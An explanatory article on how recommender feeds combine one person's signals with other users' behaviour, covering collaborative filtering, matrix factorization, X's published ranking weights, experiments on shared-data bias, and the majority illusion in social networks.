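# Individual control over personalized feeds that pool many people's signals

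## How a feed combines one person's signals with everyone else's

A personalized feed is a list of posts, videos or other items that an online platform selects and orders for each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and X all offer one. The software that produces the list, called a recommender system, uses records of behaviour. Most of those records come from other people, so a person's feed can change even if they do nothing differently.

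In an experiment on a recommender system with millions of users, engineers changed the ranking in some countries so that recently published items came up more often. People in the other countries, where the algorithm stayed the same, also began to consume more recent content, as Li, Wang and Wang (2025) recount in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed the data in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* and found the effect strongest in untreated countries whose people tended to engage with the same content as people in the treated ones. Their explanation is that users in the treated countries reacted to many new items, and the unchanged algorithm, which trained on the same pool of reactions, then recommended new items to people with similar interests elsewhere.

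The evidence is a correlation between countries, and Brennan and colleagues concede that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous. Two details support their interpretation. The engineers assigned whole countries to one version or the other, which makes it unlikely that friends simply passed the new items along. Among the treated countries, the correlation was close to zero, whereas a general trend toward newer content would presumably have produced a correlation there too.

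Engineers encounter this effect mainly as a measurement problem, because a group that keeps the old algorithm no longer shows what that algorithm would do by itself. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes experiments with this flaw as pervasive in the industry. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that in a complex social system, nothing fully isolates the people in a control group from the choices of the people in the treatment group. This also affects readers' control over their feeds, because other people's choices help produce what they see.

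### From signals to the screen

A signal is any recorded behaviour that a system learns from, such as a like, a follow, a rating or the time someone spends on a post. Pooled signals are signals from many people that a system uses together to decide what each person sees.

A feed first collects signals, such as clicks and viewing times, in a separate record for each person. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building recommendations at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the system learned from more than 80 billion signals every day. Platforms also use other people's signals to fill gaps in a person's record. YouTube, for example, asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, trains a model on their replies, and uses it to predict how everyone would have replied, including viewers who have never answered a survey.

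The next step is retrieval, a quick first pass that narrows the stock of posts to a set of candidates, because no large platform can practically score every post for every user. According to Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the stock consists of posts from a person's friends, Pages and groups, and a lightweight model keeps about 500. LinkedIn uses each member's network to narrow an index of more than a billion entries to tens of thousands, which it has about 120 milliseconds to score, as its engineers explain in *Connected Content Retriever* (2026). The person contributes the list of accounts they follow and their past behaviour towards those accounts. Other people supply the posts and sometimes the reason for including one. On LinkedIn, a stranger's post may become a candidate because one of the member's connections commented on it.

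For each candidate post, the system then predicts how likely this person is to like it, comment on it, share it or linger over it, and combines the predictions into a score. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, reproduces a simplified formula that multiplies the chance of a like by one, a comment by three and a share by ten, so a 1% chance of a share adds as much to the score as a 10% chance of a like. The formula also raises the score for expected viewing time and lowers it for probable clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts.

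The platform chooses the weights, while the probabilities draw on both the person's data and everyone else's. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* gives examples for posts from accounts a person does not follow. To predict whether someone will scroll on to the next post, Instagram uses how often that person scrolls on and how often others scrolled on after seeing this post. To predict whether they will turn on a video's sound, it uses how often they did so on other posts and how often other people did so on this one. Instagram uses both because, before a person has seen a post, the only reactions to it are other people's. According to Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, a post generally appears higher in a person's feed if many people have reacted well to it, and lower or not at all if they have reacted badly.

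Platforms filter posts at several points. They remove posts that break their rules before ranking, demote posts that come close to breaking them, and at the end rearrange the list so that one author or format does not fill it. A person contributes to the filtering by hiding posts, muting them or marking them "not interested". Other people contribute through deliberate judgements as well as passing reactions. At YouTube, for example, human evaluators assess videos against published guidelines, and a model extends their assessments to every video on the site.

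The last step is display, which determines the person's exposure, meaning the set and order of items they actually see. Exposure is usually much smaller than the list behind it. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) reports that by 2016, before Instagram introduced algorithmic ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. When people miss that many posts, the order of the list does much to determine which ones they see. The person still decides how far to scroll. What they do with each post, including scrolling past it, becomes a new signal for their own later feed and for other people's feeds.

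Exposure differs from engagement, which is what people do with an item after they see it. Narayanan writes that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and that even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5%. Counts of likes and comments therefore miss nearly all of what a feed shows its users. They can also give the wrong ranking of what reached people. Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) noted that the posts most people see are not necessarily the posts that draw the most reactions. Engagement also differs from belief, since someone who writes an angry comment under a post may not believe any of it. This section mainly concerns how other people's signals affect what a person sees. Showing that those signals also change what the person thinks would need separate evidence.

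### Three routes of dependence

Other people's behaviour reaches a person's feed through similar people, through connected people, and through a shared model that learns from everyone.

Recommendation through similar people is easiest to see in For You, a popular feed on the social network Bluesky that relies on almost nothing else. Anyone on Bluesky can build a feed and offer it to other users. A developer who goes by Spacecowboy runs For You from a gaming PC in a living room, and reported in *Serving the For You feed* in April 2026 that about 72,000 people load it each day. As the developer explains in foryou.club's *Bluesky For You feed playground*, the feed finds the posts a user has liked, finds other people who liked those posts, and shows the user what else those people liked. If a user liked forty posts last week and has done nothing since, their recommendations can still change as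 soon as the people who share those likes start liking something else.

Feeds combine these signals through collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's preferences from the recorded preferences of many others. These people need not know the user or share any declared interest. Goodrow, at YouTube, gives the example of a viewer who likes tennis videos. If others who like the same videos also enjoy jazz, YouTube may recommend jazz to the viewer, even if they have never watched a jazz video. In the basic version that *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) implements, the system finds users with similar liking histories and ranks the posts they liked by how many of them liked each one. Larger systems, from matrix factorization onwards, do something comparable with learned lists of numbers.

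Feeds also use the social graph, the record of who follows or befriends whom. Network-based ranking chooses and orders posts by those ties and by how others have responded. It matters whether a post is in-network, from an account the person follows, or out-of-network, from an account they do not follow. Narayanan points out that once platforms let users reshare posts, people began to see what their contacts chose to amplify as well as what their contacts wrote. A person's choice of whom to follow therefore only partly determines what reaches them through the network.

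Platforms differ widely in how much they rely on a person's social connections. *Connected Content Retriever* reports that content from a member's connections and follows makes up over 70% of what members see on LinkedIn. YouTube does not use viewers' social networks to recommend videos, according to Goodrow. Facebook falls between the two. In the first quarter of 2026, 39.0% of views in the US Feed went to posts from sources the viewer had no connection with and 19.2% to posts from friends, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*. The rest went to posts from groups, public accounts that people follow and other sources.

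The shared model's influence is harder to picture because it doesn't come from any particular person. A ranking model contains numerical settings that training adjusts until its predictions fit recorded behaviour, and a large platform does not train a separate model for each user. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a single ranking system for more than 1.2 billion members. X's published code also uses one model to rank both in-network and out-of-network posts. Each person's scores therefore depend partly on what the model has learned about how people in general respond to a type of post or a sequence of posts.

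People probably do not all affect each other's recommendations equally. Brennan and colleagues consider it improbable that, in a global system, each user's actions noticeably change the recommendations of every other user. They assume that influence grows with similarity, and the pattern between countries fits that assumption. Influence through friends therefore overlaps with influence through a shared model, because the model passes on most strongly what people with overlapping interests have done, and friends often resemble each other. The distinction still matters for control because a person can unfollow a friend but not strangers who happen to like the same posts, and with a shared model there may be no particular person to avoid.

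### Why platforms pool signals

One person's record covers too few posts to predict from on its own. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos. But a large platform holds billions of posts, so even this user has seen only a tiny fraction of them and has no record with a video that appeared this morning. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each post, almost every cell would be empty. Pooling lets a system estimate the empty cells in one row from the filled cells in other rows.

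Most people generate far less behavioural data than the heavy TikTok user. LinkedIn's engineers describe their members' activity as highly long-tailed, with a small share of members doing much of the clicking and commenting while a great many do little. Narayanan writes that for new users, who have no history yet, platforms fall back on attributes such as language and location, which quickly become less important as a behavioural record builds up. Using these attributes also pools signals, because an attribute helps only if the system has learned how other people who share it behave.

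A feed could avoid some of this dependence by matching the topics of new posts to the topics a person has liked before, or by putting the newest posts first. It could also rank by overall popularity, which still counts other people's behaviour but gives everyone the same list. YouTube's early system did this in 2008, and few people watched the videos it offered. Matching by content works better, and most platforms use it, especially for posts too new to have a history, but content alone leaves out useful information. When LinkedIn's engineers removed the data on ties between viewers and authors from their retrieval system, its recall (the share of relevant posts it finds) fell by 7.86%, even though the system still had descriptions of the posts' content.

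Splitting the pool into two groups of users, so that neither group's data trains the other's algorithm, leaves each algorithm with less to learn from, as Li and colleagues note, and the smaller group suffers most. In the extreme case, a platform would offer each user a model trained only on that user's data. Each person's feed would then be independent of everyone else's, but very probably worse.

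### What remains for the person to decide

Platforms provide user controls, which are settings or buttons that let people indicate what they want from a feed. On Facebook, a person can hide a post, snooze or unfollow an account, name favourites, press "Show more" or "Show less", or switch to a chronological view of the accounts they follow. YouTube lets viewers pause, edit or delete their watch history. These controls affect only the person's own record, list of accounts or view, not the records of the other people whose behaviour goes into the same predictions. Someone who deletes their entire history still gets recommendations from a model trained on other people's histories.

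Relying on others does not in itself reduce a person's control. Brown observes that people choose restaurants by their ratings and careers on the advice of friends, and that this seems reasonable. Goodrow's daughter got recommendations for a video maker because people who watched her favourite channel also watched him, and she became a devoted fan. But someone who takes a friend's advice knows who gave it, can ask for the reasons and can stop seeking it. The tennis viewer does not know who the jazz listeners are, and they do not know that their listening is used to make recommendations. Neither side agreed to this arrangement with the other. How much control, and what kind of consent, can a person have over an outcome that so many others help to produce?

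## How similar users' behaviour changes a person's recommendations

Collaborative filtering has two classic forms. Neighbourhood methods compare people directly. Matrix factorization describes every person and item with a short list of numbers learned from everyone's ratings together. Its formulas show exactly where other people's ratings affect what a person sees.

### Comparing people directly

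A neighbourhood method finds people whose past ratings agree with a user's and uses their opinion of an item as its prediction of the user's opinion. *Predictive Accuracy of Recommender Algorithms* (Noffsinger, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has not yet rated the film *Scarface*.

| Film | Alice | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heat* | disliked | liked | disliked | not rated |
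| *Scarface* | to be predicted | not rated | disliked | disliked |
| *Amelie* | liked | disliked | liked | liked |
| *Eat Pray Love* | liked | disliked | not rated | liked |

Users 3 and 4 agree with Alice on every film they have in common with her, so they are her nearest neighbours. Both disliked *Scarface*, so the method predicts that Alice will dislike it too and does not recommend it. If both had liked it, the method would predict that she would like it and recommend it, even though her own ratings were the same. Her neighbours can also change. If User 3 came to like *Heat* and dislike *Amelie*, they would stop resembling Alice, and their rating of *Scarface* would no longer affect her recommendations.

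A working system does this with far more people and films. It calculates degrees of similarity and turns the predictions into a ranked list.

### A vector for every person and item

Matrix factorization became prominent during the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the accuracy of Netflix's predictions by 10%. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) describes it as still widely used, and the paper's notation shows how a person's ratings combine with everyone else's.

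The method gives each user a user vector, p, and each item an item vector, q. Both are lists of numbers of the same length. The predicted preference is q·p: multiply the first number in one list by the first in the other, do the same for the remaining pairs, and add up the results. (Full versions also add terms for generous raters and generally well-liked items.) Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. One of them may turn out to track how violent a film is, but training simply chooses whatever values best reproduce the ratings people have given. It does so by minimizing

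Σ (r − q·p)² + λ (Σ‖p‖² + Σ‖q‖²)

The first sum adds up the squared prediction errors over all known ratings r. The second part penalizes large numbers so that a vector based on only a few ratings does not take extreme values. Engineers choose λ, the strength of the penalty.

A common way to solve this is to alternate. The system holds all the item vectors fixed and calculates the best user vectors, then holds those fixed and calculates the best item vectors, and repeats. While the item vectors stay fixed, each user's best vector has an exact formula:

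p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr

Here r is the list of the person's ratings, and each row of the matrix Q is the vector of an item they rated. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The product Qᵀr multiplies each rated item's vector by the person's rating and adds up the results. The inverse in front corrects for overlap, so ten ratings of nearly identical films do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

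The person supplies r and chooses which items to rate, but the numbers in Q come from everyone's ratings. Each item's vector is calculated with the same formula, using the vectors of all the people who rated the item in place of Q and their ratings of it in place of r. The effect of a five-star rating on a person's vector therefore depends on how other people's ratings have shaped that film's vector.

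Neighbourhood methods have this dependence too. Dean and colleagues show that they belong to the same family of linear models as matrix factorization, whose members differ only in how they derive the two sets of vectors from the ratings.

### How a recommendation can change while the person does nothing

Suppose a user, Ana, has the vector (1, 0.5) and her feed has room for one of two items, A and B. She has seen neither.

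| | Item vector | Calculation | Score for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Item B, at first | (0.6, 0.7) | 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Item B, after other people's new ratings | (0.5, 0.6) | 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.80 |

At first B has the higher score, so the feed shows B. Other people then rate B, and their ratings move its vector. This lowers B's score for Ana from 0.95 to 0.80, so the feed shows A instead. Ana did nothing to cause this, and her taste may not have changed. The lower score is a new estimate of how much she would like B, and it may be more accurate than the old one.

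The example holds Ana's own vector fixed, but a full refit would also change it, because her formula contains Q. Suppose her vector comes from two old ratings, a 1 for an item at (1, 0) and a 0.5 for an item at (0, 1), and let λ be zero for simplicity. The formula then gives (1, 0.5). If other people's ratings shift the second item to (0, 0.8), the same two ratings give (1, 0.625). A now scores 0.925 and B 0.875, so A still leads, but by half the previous margin.

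Such refits are routine. The music streaming service Deezer updates its vectors every week (Briand, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2021, *A Semi-Personalized System for User Cold Start Recommendation on Music Streaming Apps*). One of Deezer's two models applies matrix factorization to the listening of millions of people and gives each user and each track a vector of 256 numbers.

### Who gets the worst recommendations

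Pooling helps people most when the pool contains others like them. Researchers call people who resemble few other users "gray sheep". *The Relationship between the Consistency of Users' Ratings and Recommendation Calibration* (2019) measures how much a person differs from other users by averaging the gap between their rating of each item and that item's average rating. Someone who gives a 5 to a film that averages 2 has a gap of 3 on that film. People with large gaps have few reliable neighbours (users with similar ratings), so a system that relies on neighbours is of little use to them.

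Unusual taste can also mean a preference for obscure things, which researchers have studied more often. In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) took 3,000 users each from a music, a film and an anime service and divided each service's users into three equal groups by how much they favoured popular items. In all three datasets, a form of matrix factorization had the largest prediction errors for the group least interested in popular items. That group's average error was 0.75 on a five-point scale for films, against 0.70 for the group that most liked popular films, and 1.01 against 0.95 on a ten-point scale for anime.

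These gaps are modest, but the recommendations differed much more in how popular the items were. In films and anime, people who avoid popular items got recommendations that leaned strongly towards them. The films recommended to this low-popularity group were on average 57% more popular than those in its members' own histories, compared with 22% for the high-popularity group. For anime, the figures were 87% and 13%. Music showed the opposite pattern on this measure, which Kowald attributes to people playing the same artists repeatedly while the measure counts each artist only once.

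*BiCoRec* (2025) reported a larger gap when testing a standard model that predicts a person's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. The model's recall, the share of relevant items it placed in its top ten, was 0.0485 for users who preferred popular items and 0.003 for those who preferred less popular ones. However, the study classified people by the last item in their sequence, so part of this sixteenfold difference may arise because less popular items are harder to predict for anyone.

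In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) tested whether other people's records affect a person's recommendations by changing only those records. For each of three public datasets, they trained one model on a fifth of the users and a second on the same users plus a sample of additional people, then tested both models on the original users. Adding very active people with niche tastes raised recall for niche users by up to 10%. It also improved recommendations for the original users as a whole more than adding any other group did. On Yelp's business reviews, though, adding people of any kind brought only marginal overall gains.

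The quality of a niche listener's recommendations depends partly on whether other devoted niche listeners use the same service. If those others left, the listener's recommendations would probably get worse, no matter how carefully the listener kept rating things.

A new user's taste may be ordinary, but the system has hardly any values of r to put into the formula. Deezer sorts its established users into 1,000 segments of people with similar vectors. When someone registers, a neural network estimates their vector from anything they play, skip or like that day, along with the average vector of established users in their age group and the average vector of those in their country. Deezer then assigns the new user to the nearest segment and recommends what is most popular there. One segment, for example, consists mostly of French 18-to-24-year-olds who like rap and hip-hop.

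Briand and colleagues tested the method by comparing 50 recommended tracks with what new users played over the following 30 days. In the best version, users played 22.75% of the recommended tracks. Recommending the most popular songs to everyone achieved 8.92%, and matching tracks directly to each newcomer's own estimated vector achieved 9.58%, so treating newcomers as typical members of a group worked better than treating them as individuals. With the vectors from matrix factorization, however, the two approaches performed almost equally, at 19.00% and 18.50%.

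The newcomers who did nothing on their first day, about 5% of the total, had the lowest hit rate, at 17.74%. Deezer had only their age and country, so their recommendations came almost entirely from strangers who shared both. A few plays, skips or likes raised the hit rate, which gives new users an unusually direct way to improve their recommendations.

### Evidence that one group's data change another group's recommendations

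When engineers test two algorithms on separate groups of users but train both on everyone's reactions, each group's behaviour can change what the other sees. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error "symbiosis bias". Their experiment with newer content in some countries is the most direct field evidence that one group's behaviour affects another's recommendations in this way.

Real users in that experiment might have influenced each other in some way other than through the data. The same researchers ruled this out in a simulation of 100 users who chose among items over 100 rounds and never communicated, so the training data were the only link between them. Sharing data still distorted how well an algorithm appeared to work in most comparisons. In the most severe cases, it exaggerated nearly tenfold the rate at which users took up items.

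Li and colleagues explain mathematically why an algorithm can gain so much from another group's data. An algorithm has to explore to discover what people like, which means showing some people items whose appeal it does not yet know. The reactions go into the shared pool, but only the people shown these items sit through the bad ones. In the researchers' analysis, a "greedy" algorithm, which always picks whatever has the best record so far, can settle on the wrong option when it runs alone, and its expected losses grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its total expected losses stay below a fixed limit. In a feed, some people's recommendations may therefore improve because others put up with worse ones.

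Zheng and Zhao (2025) report in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that new ranking methods at the gaming platform Roblox showed small gains in tests on some users and consistently larger gains after full launch. One explanation is that during a test the new method trains mainly on the behaviour of the majority, who still use the old one. But creators may also adapt their work once a change reaches everyone, and the paper gives no figures that would separate the two causes.

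In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect in a live advertising system, where a model chooses which ad to show and how much to bid for the space. They let a reference model run alone for two days and learn only from its own results, then ran it alongside an older model for two days and trained new versions on different shares of the mixed data. The version that used all of the data had a click rate of 3.13%, against 1.19% for the reference. A version that used none of the older model's data still reached 2.58%, so pooling cannot account for the whole gap. The test covered a single advertiser for three days, and the margins of error are wide.

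The simulation is more informative because the right answer is known. When all of the other model's data was used, the choice of ads was about eight times as far from the reference as when none was used. The closest match came from keeping only the 22% of the other model's records where both models would have picked the same ad. Other people's data can thus improve a person's recommendations if it comes from similar choices, but can distort them otherwise.

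### What happens as the loop continues

Recommendations affect what people choose, and their choices train the next round of recommendations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports this loop on a large short-video platform. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed some randomly chosen users more videos of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. Their late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the increase outlasted the campaign by several weeks. According to the researchers, the system had previously shown some of these users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them, and the campaign produced the missing data, which led the system to recommend more celebrity videos.

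The experiment also suggests that a person's own signals still affect their recommendations despite pooling, even when the effect is the opposite of what a campaign intended. The treated users continued to differ from the others for weeks, which would be hard to explain if the system had applied what it learned equally to everyone.

To study longer periods, researchers mostly rely on simulations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, took real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records and simulated two further years with eight different recommender systems, retraining them every month. They varied how often the simulated users followed recommendations, from never to always. They measured individual diversity by how evenly a person spreads their consumption over the items they consume, and collective diversity by how evenly all users together spread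 theirs over all the items.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often had more diverse individual consumption. On Amazon, the individual effect was small, but collective diversity generally fell. With one system, concentration rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did, on an index from 0 (all items equally popular) to 1. With three of the systems, people bought a somewhat wider mix of items, but the average overlap between two users' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, collective diversity changed little, and overlap rose by 15% at most.

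However, tracking the same users over time showed that individual diversity fell steadily in both datasets, regardless of how often people followed recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is an artefact of comparing end points, and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

Their evidence for the decline is consistent, but it does not show that recommendations cause it. They report the same decline however often simulated users follow recommendations, even when users ignore them altogether. Some of it may therefore come from how the simulation models independent choice, in which 40% of the items a user considers come from their own past favourites and another 40% from what is popular overall. The collective results on Amazon are stronger evidence that recommendations have an effect, because concentration there generally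 rose as people followed them more often. Even so, the eight systems differed a great deal, so the narrowing of collective taste depends partly on a system's design. For example, one that recommends items similar to a person's earlier purchases also sent some attention to niche products.

All users in each simulation follow recommendations at the same rate, so the study cannot show what happens to one person who ignores them while everyone else follows them. The formulas suggest that such a person's record would stay distinct, but their predictions would still be based on item vectors that the other users had shaped.

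### Whether one person's weight matters

A single person's ratings have almost no weight among millions, so one could object that talk of users changing each other's feeds is exaggerated. If 10,000 people have rated item B, each contributes roughly one ten-thousandth of the evidence for its vector, and the vector would barely change if Ana withdrew her rating.

But for the same reason, Ana cannot keep B where it was when thousands of other people's ratings move it. Her own ratings carry too little weight, and her predictions still depend on the pooled ratings. She can change her own vector by rating more items or different ones, and this may change her recommendations a good deal, but the item vectors still determine how each new rating moves her vector. To move B deliberately, she would need many other people to act with her.

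One person's influence on other people's recommendations is small, but it is larger for items with fewer ratings. In the data that Kowald used, the average film had 184 ratings and the average item in the music dataset only 11. Someone who listens to an obscure artist may therefore noticeably affect what the artist's few other listeners are recommended. Even with only 11 listeners, the other ten together influence that person's recommendations far more than he or she influences theirs.

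## How followed accounts and other people's reactions shape the ranking

Following an account is one of the clearest ways for people to indicate what they want in their feed. They can see and edit the list of accounts they follow, although they can't look up the strangers whose ratings resemble their own. On a social network, the list seems to give them direct control over what they see.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is the best place to test this because it publishes code for its "For You" feed, in a repository that SpaceXAI maintains on the code-sharing site GitHub. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that X released the current system on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to. A major update followed on 15 May. On 13 August X added its ranking formula's weights, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*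 (2026), an article on a Russian security news site. X has kept changing the weights since.

### Where the posts come from

X builds a new feed each time someone requests it. A system called Thunder stores recent posts from all users and supplies the in-network posts, which are those from accounts the person follows.

The list of followed accounts limits what Thunder can supply, but the people who run those accounts decide what to post and can repost people the user never chose to follow. If Ana follows a cycling club and the club reposts a politician, the politician's post becomes a candidate for her feed. The published scoring code then looks up predictions for the original post and its author, so the model estimates how Ana will react to the politician rather than to the club.

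Out-of-network posts come mainly from a system called Phoenix, which searches the rest of X with a "two-tower" model. One tower uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to turn a person's features and sequence of past actions into a list of numbers. The other tower turns each post into a list of numbers. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, as matrix factorization does with user and item vectors, then retrieves the posts with the highest totals. The posts Ana gets depend on her own history, on what other people post, and on other people's recorded reactions, which train the model that processes her history.

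Strangers' reactions also affect which posts get this far. In early December 2026, Mick, an X user who reads every release of the code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a post's first like and its 32nd each open another way for strangers to find it. X also uses early likes to help choose which new posts from accounts with under 50,000 followers to try out on people who don't follow those accounts.

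X then removes some candidates, including posts the person has already seen, posts more than 48 hours old, posts from accounts they have blocked or muted, and posts containing words they have muted. Blocking and muting let a person exclude particular authors and words, whatever other people think of them.

### How other people's reactions enter the score

For each remaining post, a second transformer predicts how likely the person is to react in various ways. X's documentation for the May release lists 15 reactions. Most are favourable, such as liking, replying, reposting and following the author, but others include pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

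The model's inputs are the user, the posts and authors in the user's history, what the user did with them, and the candidate post with its author. *Phoenix*, the description of the model that accompanied the January release, does not list a post's number of likes among these inputs. Other people's reactions affect the ranking less visibly, through training that fits the model to recorded behaviour. If people with histories like Ana's often reply to an author, the model will tend to predict that Ana will reply too.

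A comment in X's code supports this reading. According to Antipov, the comment says that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reacting. X also limits organized attacks by counting a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached the person in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have much less effect than expected for its size.

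X combines the predictions into a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the reaction)

These are some of the weights that X published in August:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
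| Report | −234 |

According to a correction X added the next day, the formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will react in that way, not by the number of likes or reports the post has received. Some readers had wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less probable than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score.

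X states that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. That describes how the model predicts reactions, but the company still chooses how much each reaction counts. In Mick's record, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Each step was an increase of exactly 10% in size, which suggests that someone at X adjusts the number by hand. By early December the weight had reached −55.72, and the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. Ana's feed can therefore change even when neither her behaviour nor anyone else's has.

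In the August configuration, X also multiplied the score of an out-of-network post by 0.75. It halved the score of an author's second post in the feed and reduced later ones further, down to a quarter. Another step rearranges the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the system selects 50 posts but shows only 35 because checks for rule-breaking content come after the ranking and may remove some.

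The table shows whose behaviour enters at each stage.

| Part of the system | What the person contributes | What others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Thunder | Accounts followed, blocked and muted | Posts, replies and reposts from followed accounts |
| Phoenix retrieval | Past engagement | Posts from everyone else, and the reactions that trained the model |
| Ranking transformer | Past engagement | The reactions that trained the model |
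| Weighted sum | Nothing beyond the predictions | X's choice of weights |
| Out-of-network adjustment | Whether they follow the author | X's choice of multiplier |

### A worked example

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10, and the formula ignores all other reactions. These weights are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, although X's August weights for the two reactions have the same ratio. Ana's feed has two candidate posts, P and Q.

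| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.30 |
| Post Q | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.25 |
| Post P, after a change in pooled behaviour | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 |

P comes first, although Ana is twice as likely to like Q. Then people with histories similar to Ana's see P, and few of them reply. The model lowers its estimate of Ana's chance of replying to P from 2% to 1%, and this change of one percentage point is enough to move Q to the top.

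Suppose Ana follows Q's author but not P's. X's out-of-network multiplier of 0.75 lowers P's original score from 0.30 to 0.225, which puts it behind Q. If Ana follows P's author, the multiplier no longer applies and P returns to the top. But after the change in pooled behaviour, P scores only 0.20 even if she follows its author. Ana's choice of whom to follow decides the order when the scores are close, but other people's reactions can move the scores too far apart for her choice to matter.

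Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that the posts' reach might have grown by less or more than that. A higher score gives a post a better position, which brings reactions that change later scores, so these scores shouldn't be read as shares of attention.

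### What the published code leaves out

X said in August that it wanted people to find out for themselves "why they see particular content", Social Media Today reported, but the code allows this only in part. Researchers told Engadget in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the January release lacked the transparency they would need to understand how X works. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann observed that earlier versions of the code openly showed special treatment of Musk's posts, whereas the current version leaves the selection to a transformer. Reading the code doesn't reveal the preferences a model has learned, because they are stored in its trained weights.

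The August release supplied the weights and the code for training Phoenix, but not the trained parameters. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, also lists the store of who follows whom and the method of compiling each person's history among the unpublished parts. An outsider can therefore trace where other people's behaviour enters the ranking, but cannot calculate how much of Ana's feed results from it without measurements of what people see.

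### When a rare view looks common

Even without any ranking, the accounts a person follows can give a misleading picture of what people in general think. In a group of ten, for example, nine people might each be linked only to the tenth, Bea, who holds a view that nobody else shares. Only 10% of the group holds that view, but every contact the other nine have holds it.

Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, call this the "majority illusion": many people find that most of their contacts share some trait that is rare in the network as a whole. It arises because well-connected people appear in many others' lists of contacts. If p(k) is the share of people with k contacts and ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts, the chance that a randomly chosen end of a link belongs to someone with k contacts is

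q(k) = k × p(k) / ⟨k⟩

In Bea's group, one person in ten has nine contacts and the average is 1.8, so q(9) = 9 × 0.1 / 1.8 = 0.5. Bea is only a tenth of the group but accounts for half of the link ends, nine of 18, because she is at one end of all nine links.

The illusion can also occur in less extreme networks. Lerman and colleagues draw a network of 14 people in which three have a trait, and at least half of every other person's contacts have it. If three different people in the same network have the trait instead, everyone else sees it in fewer than half of their contacts. In a model where people adopt a behaviour once half of their contacts have it, the behaviour spreads to all 14 people in the first case but not in the second.

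The researchers also generated larger networks, each with 10,000 members, and gave the trait to 5% of the members. In networks with a few very well-connected members and many poorly connected ones, 60% to 80% of people could see the trait in most of their contacts. The illusion grew stronger as the trait became more concentrated among well-connected people, and as those people had more links to poorly connected ones. It was much weaker when everyone had a similar number of contacts.

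They also used three real networks. Among political blogs that linked to one another, up to 60–70% could see a trait in most of the blogs they were connected to, though only 20% of all the blogs had it. The effect was smaller among mutual followers on the news site Digg, and smaller still among physicists who had written papers together. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives another example, from a karate club with 34 members. If the trait were assigned to eight of them, 24 of the other 26 would find it in at least half of their friends.

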